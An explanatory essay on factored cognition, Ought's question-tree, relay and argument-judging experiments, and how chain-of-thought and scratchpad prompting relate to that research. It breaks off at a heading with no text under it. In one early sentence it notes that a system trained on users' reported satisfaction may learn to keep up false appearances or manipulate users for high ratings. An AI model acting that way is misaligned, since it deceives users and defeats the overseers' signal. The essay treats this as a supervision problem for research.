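# Factored Cognition Research and the Origins of Decomposition Prompting and Language-Model Agents

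## Factored cognition, and how influence on a later method can be tested

Factored cognition means breaking a hard piece of reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks and giving each to a worker who sees little of the whole. AI safety researchers took up the idea around 2018 as a way to supervise machines more capable than their supervisors, and the non-profit Ought made factored cognition its main project. Within a few years, researchers elsewhere were getting much better results from language models by having them split problems up. The similarity raises the question of whether these researchers got the idea from the safety researchers, from another source, or from no particular source.

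A language model is a program that continues text. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) gives the example of "I went to the", which a model might complete with "coffee shop". Large models, which learn from billions of samples of internet text, can do far more than this, because people can write many tasks as text to continue. The text that the user supplies is called the prompt. It may describe the task, such as translating a sentence into French, or show a few worked examples for the model to follow. Prompting happens after training and does not change the model, which matters for the comparison with the safety research.

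### Answers that no overseer can check whole

Training a model requires some signal of whether its output was good. In Go the rules provide that signal, and in photograph labelling a person can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is concerned with tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. One person can't do these tasks alone, or take in enough of the material to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting to see how the economy turns out would give a signal, but each one would take several years. A proxy that is easy to measure and roughly tracks what people want would be faster, but a system trained to maximise the satisfaction its users report may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

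The proposal is that an overseer who can't check a whole task may still manage its pieces. Christiano and Amodei use the example of defending a computer network in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work. A person splits the task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. Repeated splitting eventually leads to questions like whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. This assumes that people can find such splits and that they can handle the smallest pieces, and neither assumption is obvious.

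Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents the same idea as a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. It then supposes that you can give up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who each have 15 minutes of their own but work so fast that you get their answers immediately. Each copy also has 100 assistants, and so on. Ought left open which tasks, if any, could not be done this way.

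Christiano had already described the limiting case in 2016 under the name HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers as that person would with the help of the same machine, and so on without end. HCH is a definition, and nobody proposes to run it with real people. If each person had 100 assistants, the first three levels below the top would contain 1,010,100 assistants. At 15 minutes each, one answer would take about 250,000 hours of work.

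### The amplification loop

Iterated amplification is a training scheme that aims to get the benefit of the tree without paying for it. Let $H$ be the person and $X$ the model, and write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of the model. Given a question $Q$, the person poses a subquestion $Q_1$ and receives the model's answer $A_1 = X(Q_1)$, then poses $Q_2$, and after $k$ of these writes a final answer $A$. The model then trains on the pair $(Q, A)$, so that it learns to produce $A$ directly. As a series of rounds:

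$$X_{n+1} \approx \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

In words, the next model imitates what the person managed with the present model's help. The first model, $X_0$, answers at random, so the person gets no use out of it and $X_1$ learns only the easy answers that the person can give unaided. A person with several copies of $X_1$ can do slightly harder questions, $X_2$ learns those, and the process goes on. If the imitation were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree while a call to the model cost the same as before. (In the 2018 implementation the rounds ran together as one continuous process, and a second model learned to imitate the person's splitting and combining, so that the person had less to do.)

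In iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues split problems up only to generate training data. The trained model need not decompose anything, and they allow that it may solve the problem in a totally different manner. Decomposition prompting, the family of methods in which a language model splits up a problem and solves the parts, involves no training, and the model does the splitting every time it answers a question. It therefore resembles iterated amplification less than it first appears to, and is closer to factored cognition, which does not specify any training.

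Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, with a hard-coded algorithm doing the splitting instead of a person. The model learned the problems almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting per problem, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up questions of real interest. Ought tested this with human participants between 2018 and 2020.

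### One question, three ways

A simple arithmetic problem can show how the methods differ. Elsa has five apples and Anna has two more than Elsa. How many apples do they have together? *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used this problem as a worked example in its prompts.

Under factored cognition, a coordinator reads the problem and writes subquestions for workers who cannot see one another. One worker gets the facts about Elsa and Anna, is asked how many apples Anna has, and returns 7. Another, who is told nothing about Elsa, Anna or apples, gets "What is 5 + 7?" and returns 12. The addition has to wait for Anna's number, which is why the definition says "mostly" independent. If the problem had included a third child with twice as many apples as Elsa, another worker could have calculated that child's number while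 the first was calculating Anna's.

In least-to-most prompting the model starts by listing the easier subproblems: how many does Anna have, and how many do they have together? A second call to the model poses the first of these and gets 7. A third call repeats all of that, the 7 included, and poses the final question. Each step has the earlier ones in view. (For this particular problem Zhou and colleagues let the model do the listing and the solving in one pass, and kept separate calls for other tasks.)

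Chain-of-thought prompting uses one call and produces one stream of text. The model writes that Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples, so the two girls have 5 + 7 = 12, and then stops. Zhou and colleagues made their chain-of-thought prompt by deleting the list of subquestions from the least-to-most version, so the text of the two is nearly the same.

The three differ in how much information each step has. Suppose the person asking adds, "I think it's ten." In a chain of thought, that hint stays in the context throughout and may bias the reasoning towards ten without the model mentioning it. The worker given "What is 5 + 7?" doesn't see the hint. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had this kind of bias in mind when they had a model answer each subquestion in a fresh context, which they call factored decomposition.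 They also tested an intermediate form that keeps the subquestions and answers in one stream. By this measure, least-to-most prompting is closer to chain of thought than to factored cognition, even though its use of the word "subproblems" makes it sound like the latter.

### Evidence of influence, from weak to strong

Claims about where a method came from can rest on several kinds of evidence. From roughly weakest to strongest, these are resemblance, an earlier date, citation, acknowledgement, shared people, shared code and the inventors' own account.

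A later method's resemblance to factored cognition proves little about influence, because splitting problems up is an old idea. Merge sort, which sorts a list by sorting its two halves and merging them, dates from 1945, and computer science students learn the strategy as "divide and conquer". Christiano's toy experiments also use a textbook version of it, in which applying a shuffling rule $2k$ times is split into applying it $k$ times and then $k$ times again.

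Crowdsourcing also breaks tasks into parts, but for human workers. Requesters on online labour markets divide a job into pieces small enough for strangers to do, and design the divisions to guard against the limits of any one worker. In the editing workflow Find-Fix-Verify, some workers mark the passages that need attention, others rewrite them, and others check the rewrites. An early system named Turkomatic had workers split the tasks themselves and passed the pieces on to more workers, a process close to a factored-cognition tree. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) surveys 107 papers on crowdsourcing and on chains of model calls, and presents three case studies that rebuilt crowdsourcing workflows with language models. Someone who knew the crowdsourcing literature could have arrived at decomposition prompting without having heard of Ought.

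Dates can rule out a source, but an earlier date is only weak evidence of influence. Ought presented factored cognition in May 2018, more than three years before *AI Chains*. Merge sort also breaks a problem into smaller ones and came some seven decades before either, but that doesn't show that it influenced them.

Citation is better evidence of influence, though weaker than one might hope. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors across academic fields how much specific references had influenced the research choices in their papers. Respondents rated 54% of 17,154 references as having had minor or very minor influence, where "minor" meant something like an extra sentence in the discussion. They had discovered about four in ten only after the early stage of the project, by which time the main choices had probably been made. A single reference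 to Ought in a paper on prompting would therefore suggest only about an even chance that Ought had much influence on it. The survey covers only references that authors did make, so it can't measure how often papers fail to cite work that influenced them.

An acknowledgement shows contact. Ought thanks Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Jeff Wu and others for feedback on its account of factored cognition, so they had seen some of the material, but this doesn't show whether they used it later. People who worked on both factored cognition and a later method are stronger evidence of influence, since people readily pass on ideas in conversation. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021), another survey of citing authors, found that influence was most strongly associated with knowing the author of the cited work personally. That is only a correlation, and people tend to know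 others who work on the same problems, whose work they would have read anyway.

Nobody doubts that iterated amplification influenced Ought, so the case is a useful example of a proven link. Christiano sat on Ought's board, and Ought describes factored cognition as a central component of his approach. In a proven link like this one, several kinds of evidence support the influence, and the influenced group acknowledges it.

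Shared code is strong but narrow evidence of influence. If one program imports or copies another, the files show the dependence, but it may concern a convenience unrelated to the idea. A library's date can also rule it out as a route of influence. Ought dates its Interactive Composition Explorer, a library for writing programs out of model calls, to September 2022, four months after least-to-most prompting appeared, so any influence Ought had on that method did not come through the library.

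The remaining evidence is the inventors' own account of what influenced them. In *Measuring academic influence* (2015), the researchers let citing authors decide which references had influenced them, because they knew of no more reliable judge. They granted that authors can be wrong, absorb an idea without noticing, or keep quiet about an influence out of professional jealousy. Such accounts are still informative where they exist. Wu and colleagues say explicitly that "pipelining" and "microtasking" in crowdsourcing inspired their chains of prompts. Zhou and colleagues took the name "least-to-most" from educational psychology, where it refers to a progressive series of prompts that help a student learn a skill. This is weaker evidence, because a name can be borrowed without the method.

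EleutherAI, a grassroots AI research group, provides an example in the other direction. Its researchers gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and explicitly presented the work as preliminary evidence on factored cognition, so the link doesn't have to be inferred. On the simplest problems, the model got 66% right when it wrote out the steps and 15% when it answered directly. But the model wrote all its steps in a single stream, with no isolated workers, so by the definitions above the experiment used chain of thought rather than factored cognition.

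Under the historian Quentin Skinner's stricter standard for claims of influence, the borrower must have known the earlier work and must have been unable to find the idea elsewhere or think of it independently. A claim about decomposition in general can't meet the second condition, because the idea was also available from merge sort and Turkomatic. How much that should count against the safety research depends on what would have happened without it. A claim about a particular feature is more likely to meet the standard. That feature can't be the use of isolated workers, because crowdsourcing already had them. It also can't be training a model on its own assisted answers, because Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to Expert Iteration, an earlier technique for learning board games. They claimed a new way of doing this with no outside score to learn from, where the only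 standard is how a person splits the question and combines the answers.

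## Ought's experiments with people, 2018 to 2020

Factored cognition can only help with supervision if hard problems can be split into small pieces, which was an open question in 2018. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher who founded Ought, divided it into two questions in a talk that Ought posted to an AI safety forum that December. The first was whether many people, each spending no more than about 15 minutes on a problem, can match one person who works on it for as long as it takes, for essentially all important tasks. The second was whether, if they can, large enough trees of such people would do better than any other systematic way of solving problems. Stuhlmüller later added that a positive answer would not be a safety method on its own, because someone would still have to work out how to train AI systems with it. He also thought a positive answer would be useful outside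 AI safety, such as in tools that let people delegate thinking to one another.

Christiano argued publicly for Ought in July 2019, calling it "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment" (quoted in Ought's *What we do and why*, 2019). (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) He compared an AI system trained to maximise a score to an expert who works only for the reward. If people could find a way to reward experts for good answers without being able to check the answers themselves, the same method might work for training AI systems. He wanted the method to work well with human experts before AI systems were strong enough to replace them.

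Much of Ought's money came from people who already held this view. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on AI risk, recommended $525,000 for Ought in 2018, partly because it trusted Christiano's judgement. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and gave Ought a grant himself. The Future of Life Institute added $225,000 over two years, specifically for factored cognition. In February 2020 Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in new donations, about 92% of it from Open Philanthropy and Christiano.

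### Question trees and pointers

The basic unit of Ought's design was the workspace, a page with one question and one person assigned to it. That person could answer, write notes, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion went to somebody else in a new workspace, who saw only the subquestion and not the problem it came from. Each workspace also had a budget, such as an amount of time, which the person could divide among the subquestions. Since everyone left after a few minutes, they had to write down whatever the group knew about the problem somewhere in the tree of workspaces.

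Some questions are about texts too long to include in the question, such as why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car. Ought therefore let people put pointers in their messages, which were links to other text that the recipient could choose to open. Answers could contain pointers too, so a worker could return a long essay without the person who asked the question having to read it all. Stuhlmüller expected much of the work to become mechanical as a result. For example, a worker might apply an instruction to every item in a list without knowing what the items were about.

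In principle, a tree like this can carry out any computation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this with a program that recorded a person's actions and reused them. According to the December 2018 update from Ought (2018), he worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and the program could then evaluate every other expression without him. It was still unclear whether people with a few minutes each could come up with the right procedure. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case was an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A typical reader has built up concepts and intuitions over the earlier chapters, and Stuhlmüller was unsure how a crowd of strangers could replace these with written notes.

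### Reading questions at 90 seconds a turn

By July 2018 Ought had built two prototypes but had only tried them informally, with one person filling in the whole tree. Ought (2018) admitted in that month's update that it should already have run a basic experiment with several people. Towards the end of the year it ran seven hour-long experiments, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of them, the participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

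A question that takes one person five or ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, roughly twelve times as long, so they finished only a few of the questions they started. If those hours are elapsed time, with several people working at once, the total labour was greater still. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that these experiments hadn't reached the really difficult part.

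The 90-second limit was also a poor way to make people split up a problem. It made them frantic, which may have made the questions harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced "oracles", people with full background knowledge and no such limits, who answered the subquestions that everyone already expected to be manageable. This left more time for the doubtful parts of the tree, but a finished tree with oracles is weaker evidence than one without, because some of its answers came from people who knew the full background.

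Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the early participants knew the research background, which probably helped them. Ought planned to move on to paid contractors.

### Programming in relay

Between September and November 2018 Ought also tried a looser arrangement, based on an idea of the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. A programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to another programmer, who had not seen the problem before. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually need a computer program to solve. One of the simpler ones asks in how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, reported that 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of work altogether. (Ought's update from December 2018 gives 98 users,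 281 turns and 47 hours for what is evidently the same experiment.)

The score of four out of 40 may partly reflect how little time the players had. The 281 ten-minute turns averaged about 70 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Even a modest loss of efficiency from the handovers would leave many problems unfinished. Goldhaber and Evans had no proper comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably less efficient".

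On a problem called Prize Strings, three players built on one another's work and quickly got the answer. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, ran to 41 players and failed, probably because nobody found a single wrong line of code. Ten minutes was too short to both understand a large program and search it for a mistake. One player, commenting under the report, remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes using the whole turn to read. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that someone could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

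Relay tested the time limit but not the isolation, because every player could see the original problem and everything written so far. A strict test of factored cognition would have given them less to read. Goldhaber, who built the software, said in the discussion that little could be concluded about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused the failures.

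### From solving a problem to judging an answer

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to solve problems by splitting them up and instead asked them to judge answers that way, an approach it called factored evaluation. Ought gave several reasons for the change. Solving anything interesting by decomposition required enormous trees of subproblems. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with Sudoku. And if an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers in its own way, there is little point in rebuilding that ability from 15-minute pieces of work. The last reason distinguishes Ought's approach from later prompting methods, which split problems to produce better answers. Ought still expected deployed systems to use decomposition for both solving and judging.

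Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the text of Stuhlmüller's 2019 talk, uses the example of Project Habakkuk, an aircraft carrier made of wood pulp and ice that the British considered building during the Second World War. Two experts read the Wikipedia article on it. One says the ship could have worked and the other says it couldn't. A judge who has not read the article has to decide between them, and may ask for the best argument for the first answer and then how strong that argument is. The experts also disagree about the argument's strength, so that question goes to a new judge, who sees only the question and their answers. This continues until a judge can decide without asking more questions.

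The main series of experiments used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. One expert was honest and the other tried to get the judge to accept a wrong answer, but neither could misquote the review. By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week in total.

Ought reported that it had not shown the method to work reliably. It had hoped that participants would develop good ways of questioning the experts as they played to win, but they mostly found tricks specific to the rules of the game or to the album reviews. The trees were again too large. After more than two months, in which 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, one tree still had no answer to its top-level question. In response, Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to dispute and concede the rest.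 Its staff also took over devising strategies and began testing them on much smaller trees.

### One step of an argument at a time

Ought (2020) published the most careful of these tests that January, as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim, true or false, with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations to rebut each step.

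Judges saw a single step and gave a probability that it held. Some had to assume that the subclaims were true and judge whether the main claim followed, while others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. This is stricter than debate, a related proposal for supervising AI in which the judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

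The main analysis covers 49 such arguments and 2,722 judgements. For each depth of argument, Ought looked for the rule that accepted the most true claims while more than 80% of the accepted claims were true:

| What judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
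| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting everything would have scored 51%, so the arguments helped, and people who had each seen one step could together tell some sound arguments from unsound ones. Adding the subclaims hardly helped beyond that, and Ought said its results don't show whether the two kinds of argument differ. This is weak evidence for factored cognition, which needs deeper trees to do better than shallow ones.

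The figures are also fragile, because Ought chose the rules after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing even the false claims. For the deepest arguments, the best rule in effect rejected a claim if the most sceptical judge rated any step below 23%. When Ought used the median judgement instead and required 75%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The claims were also not a representative sample of claims about texts, because Ought's employees wrote them and were told to choose ones that suited arguments of this shape.

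The mistakes arose because judges saw only short quotations from each review. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", so a judge would reasonably think of teenagers. Anyone who had read the review would know that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence for this was scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the rebutter could quote only 200. True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend a whole paragraph making a film sound good without ever saying outright that it is, and a few short quotations can't reproduce that effect.

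Other errors came from steps that were still too complicated. In one argument, the subclaims established that the reviewer was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement was spreading, but the reviewer actually cared about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the rebutter couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations and the flaw was in what the review didn't say.

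Ought proposed letting rebutters explain themselves, simplifying the steps, and building larger trees, which it hoped would eventually handle claims about whole collections of books. It had tested none of these changes. In Ought's list of its own posts, the donations of February 2020 come after the experiment, followed by work on forecasting and then Elicit, its research assistant.

### From a person with 650 characters to a model call

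Stuhlmüller had language models in mind well before Ought built products on them. In the 2019 talk, he asked listeners to imagine that the two competing answers were samples from a language model, with the judge's choice as its training signal. The design also fits a language model fairly well. Ought treated the worker as a fixed mapping from what is on the page to an action, with no memory of anything else. A call to a language model works this way by default, since nothing carries over to the next call unless a program passes it on. With people, Ought could only approximate this. Its pool of participants was small, and many of them judged several steps of the same argument. Ought avoided this where the schedule allowed, and threw out judgements from participants who said that what they had already seen had influenced them.

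Both also have a limit on how much they can read. The Pitchfork judges could read 650 characters, a little over 100 words, while GPT-3 in 2020 could read about 1,500 words. Ought's judges could easily have read the whole review, but Ought limited them in order to imitate a judge who is out of their depth. GPT-3's limit came from how its developers had built it, and later models can read far more.

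This affects which failures carry over to models. The relay players ran out of time to read, which is hardly a problem for a model that takes in ten pages in seconds. The attempts with film reviews failed because the judge never received the relevant text, and a model that saw only the "kids" and "brats" quotations would have the same trouble. Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting avoid this because they leave out the isolation, which caused much of the difficulty but was also the part of the design that Ought most wanted to test.

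These results would have given little encouragement to someone trying to make AI more capable. Splitting up a task made people slower at answering reading-comprehension questions and probably at programming, and Ought never showed a group of isolated workers outperforming one person who had the whole problem. The experiments could have suggested a way to organise model calls, but they gave no reason to expect that it would improve the answers.

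One side project was closer to the later methods. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, to break questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" into subquestions. The system looked up each subquestion on Google, combined the results, and correctly answered about 30% of the questions in a public dataset. On numerical estimates, such as the weight of all the world's beards, the model's decomposition matched the human one only 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach was promising. The project used a language model to decompose questions more than two years before least-to-most prompting, but Ought had to train the model on examples of decomposition, whereas the later method needs only a prompt.

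### Who was reading

There is little evidence that anyone outside AI safety read this work before 2022, and no earlier paper on prompting is known to cite the relay or film-review experiments. Ought presented the project in 2018 at two AI safety research centres, in Berkeley and Oxford, and at a seminar held jointly by the Oxford group and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It published mainly on its own website and on safety forums. Open Philanthropy had not expected many academic papers from its grant and considered any a bonus. In slides on *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, a related project with Ought, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) joked about spending a million dollars and getting no conference paper.

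Some people outside Ought knew about the experiments. Ought had a review board of ten academics, including professors at Stanford, Harvard and Wharton, to advise on its experimental methods. Staff from OpenAI, which was building language models, took part in the question-tree sessions and the relay. Jeff Wu of OpenAI (not the Wu who co-wrote *AI Chains*) helped train GPT-2 for the decomposition project. By the standards of the previous section, this direct contact is stronger evidence of a possible route of influence than a citation would be, although many of the people involved already knew the safety research.

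The forum copy of Stuhlmüller's talk lists posts and comments that link to it. Eighteen date from before 2022, all on safety or effective altruism forums, and eight of those are issues of a single alignment newsletter. The list includes only links within such forums, so it would not show citations in academic papers or whether anyone who heard the talk at the DeepMind seminar later used the idea.

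## Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google Brain published the method that made written-out working a normal part of using language models. *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) changed only the examples at the start of the prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans with three balls in each. An ordinary prompt would give the question and then just the answer, 11. The new prompt put the working in between: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such examples, a model usually writes out its own working before it answers the next question.

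A language model produces text in tokens, often a word or part of a word, and does a fixed amount of computation for each. If the answer has to come first, the model must solve the whole problem within that fixed amount. Writing out steps first might help because it gives the model more computation and lets it use earlier results that are already in the text. Wei and colleagues describe this as allowing models to "decompose" a problem. Ought uses the same word, but in chain-of-thought prompting the model can see the earlier steps as it writes each new one.

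### Which models benefit

The main test was GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems from OpenAI. PaLM, Google's largest model, with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the problems when it answered directly and 56.9% when its prompt included eight examples with a chain of thought. The previous best result was 55%, from a system that OpenAI had trained for the purpose.

Smaller models got nothing out of the method or did worse with it. Wei and colleagues concluded that the gains appear only at around 100 billion parameters. Their own final results on GSM8K suggest a lower and less tidy threshold:

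| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The 100 billion figure comes from the first version of the paper, which relied mostly on LaMDA, an older Google model, but PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion parameters. Scores also depend on more than size. In that first version, the original GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA both scored roughly 14%, while the 46.9% in the table comes from a later GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further.

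A problem about cutting a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces shows how a smaller model can go wrong. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest version converted the wire's length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8. Gwern (2021), in *NN Inner Monologue*, gives a toy model of why such errors matter. If a model gets each step right with probability $P$, and any mistake ruins the rest, it gets an $n$-step problem right with probability $P^n$. For five steps, a model that is 90% reliable per step succeeds about 59% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 95% of the time. A small improvement in per-step reliability therefore makes a large difference to the answers, while a weak model gains little from writing more steps because it is likely to get some of them wrong.

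A chain of thought made models the size of GPT-2, which had about 1.5 billion parameters, worse at GSM8K. This probably explains why Ought had to train GPT-2 to break up questions in 2019. Nobody could have discovered the method by prompting before a model existed that it worked on, and the first widely available one was GPT-3, in mid-2020.

Chain-of-thought prompting didn't always help even large models. On one set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it lowered the largest LaMDA model's accuracy from 25.5% to 20.6%, and on a test of everyday knowledge, it lowered GPT-3's from 79.5% to 73.5%.

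### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues also tested three variants of the method to find out which part of it was responsible for the improvement. They used the largest LaMDA model, which had solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 14.3% with a full chain of thought.

One variant, in which the model wrote only an equation before its answer, scored 5.4%. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which confuses minutes with points and is also miscalculated, since the expression equals 9, coincidentally the right answer. With a full chain of thought, the model worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added the two scores to get 9. The equation-only variant did nearly as well as the full method on easier problems, where the wording translates almost directly into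 an equation, scoring 45.9% against 46.6% on one such set.

Another variant tested whether the extra computation alone was enough to raise the score. The model wrote a row of dots, one for each character in the equation, and scored 6.4%, the same as without them. This rules out a benefit from dots only for models that haven't been trained to use them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that strings of dots can replace a chain of thought.

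The remaining variant put the reasoning after the answer, to test whether the examples helped only by getting the model to use relevant knowledge. It scored 6.1%. The contrast was even greater on a toy task of joining the last letters of two names, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". LaMDA got 77.5% right when it reasoned first and 0% when it reasoned afterwards. So the answer did depend on the steps before it, at least in this model. These results don't show whether the steps describe everything that determined the answer, which is a question of faithfulness.

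The choice of examples mattered too. Three co-authors each wrote a set for a task about tracking coin flips, and LaMDA's scores ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on the set. For reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Factored cognition assumes that people can find good ways to split up hard problems, but these two researchers could not find one even for a task that is easy for people.

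### What the Google researchers acknowledged

Wei and colleagues discuss three main predecessors at length. They credit Ling and colleagues with pioneering, in 2017, the use of ordinary language to work through maths problems in steps. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI extended this in 2021 by building GSM8K and training an existing language model on its written solutions. Nye's work on scratchpads, also from 2021, is the third. Wei and colleagues present their own advance as getting an existing model to produce the steps by prompting alone. Ling's paper came out a year before Ought presented factored cognition, so this line of research can't have begun with Ought.

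An appendix covers further related work, including explanations, program execution, logic and prompting. Wei and colleagues describe a paper there by Gabriel Recchia (2021), who trained a model to do longhand arithmetic, as perhaps the most closely related in its area. They also cite *AI Chains*, whose stated inspiration was crowdsourcing. They cite nothing by Ought or about factored cognition or iterated amplification. The reference list includes Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper, and Jeff Wu, who helped Ought with GPT-2, but only as co-authors of OpenAI papers on other subjects, such as GPT-3.

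The reference list also includes a stronger candidate for an influence, an August 2021 paper on getting language models to write programs. It was written by ten or more researchers, most of them at Google. They included Nye and several others who later worked on scratchpads, two of the three people who wrote *AI Chains*, and Maarten Bosma and Quoc Le, who later worked on chain of thought. Bosma also co-wrote the scratchpad paper, and Wei and colleagues thank four of its other authors for helpful discussions. By the ranking of evidence set out earlier, this is a strong case for influence, because shared people, citation and acknowledgement all support it. This evidence connects chain of thought to research on programs at Google, and no comparable evidence connects it to Ought.

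Two members of the team, Denny Zhou and Le, had already co-written a 2019 paper on neural networks that answer questions about numbers in a text by composing small operations. Neither Wei nor Zhou appears to have published an account of how they arrived at chain of thought, which would be the most direct evidence of its origins.

Wei and colleagues also had a different purpose from Ought, which split up reasoning so that somebody could check it. Their stated aim was to solve harder problems, and they say of the readable steps that "interpretability is just a side effect".

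### Scratchpads

The program-writing paper had shown that a language model could often write a short program that worked, but could seldom predict what a program would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suspected that this was partly because the model had to produce the result in one go, however many steps the program took. So they let it write intermediate results first, in a stretch of text they called a scratchpad.

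Nye and colleagues trained language models on 100,000 addition problems, using numbers of up to eight digits, to write out each step before the answer. To add 29 and 57, a model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Models above a certain size learned this method and could partly extend it to numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained on the answers alone failed completely on these longer numbers.

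For programs, the scratchpad was a trace, which lists each line as it runs and the value of every variable afterwards. The results varied with the amount of training data:

| Task | How the model learned it | Direct answer | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | Four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Evaluating polynomials | Training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple artificial programs | Three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
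| Simple artificial programs | Training | 20% | 41.5% |
| Programs written by people | Training on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Programs written by people | The same, plus 17,000 programs written by a model | 5.1% | 17.3% |

With little training data on realistic programs, the scratchpad did worse than answering directly. It needed more data to improve results, and reached 26.6% when Nye and colleagues added two more sources. The 26.5% for prompting on artificial programs depended on a more lenient scoring rule. The model kept misnaming the final variable and would have scored almost zero under the original rule.

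In a further experiment, they trained models with a scratchpad and then retrained them to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never used a scratchpad, so the scratchpad helped only when models wrote out the steps while solving the problem. This agrees with Google Brain's finding that reasoning after the answer does not help.

The rows with examples in the prompt already use chain-of-thought prompting, though not under that name, for a few tasks with a fixed procedure. Wei and colleagues added reasoning in ordinary language, and evidence that the same approach works on tasks for which nobody has written down an algorithm.

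Nye and colleagues describe their work as part of research on neural networks that carry out algorithms, much of it from 2014 to 2016. Some of that research trained networks to predict the output of programs, and some built networks that could vary how long they computed before answering. Nye and colleagues present the scratchpad as a simpler way to give a model variable computing time, because it doesn't require changing the network's design. They don't mention Ought or Christiano.

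### AI Dungeon in July 2020

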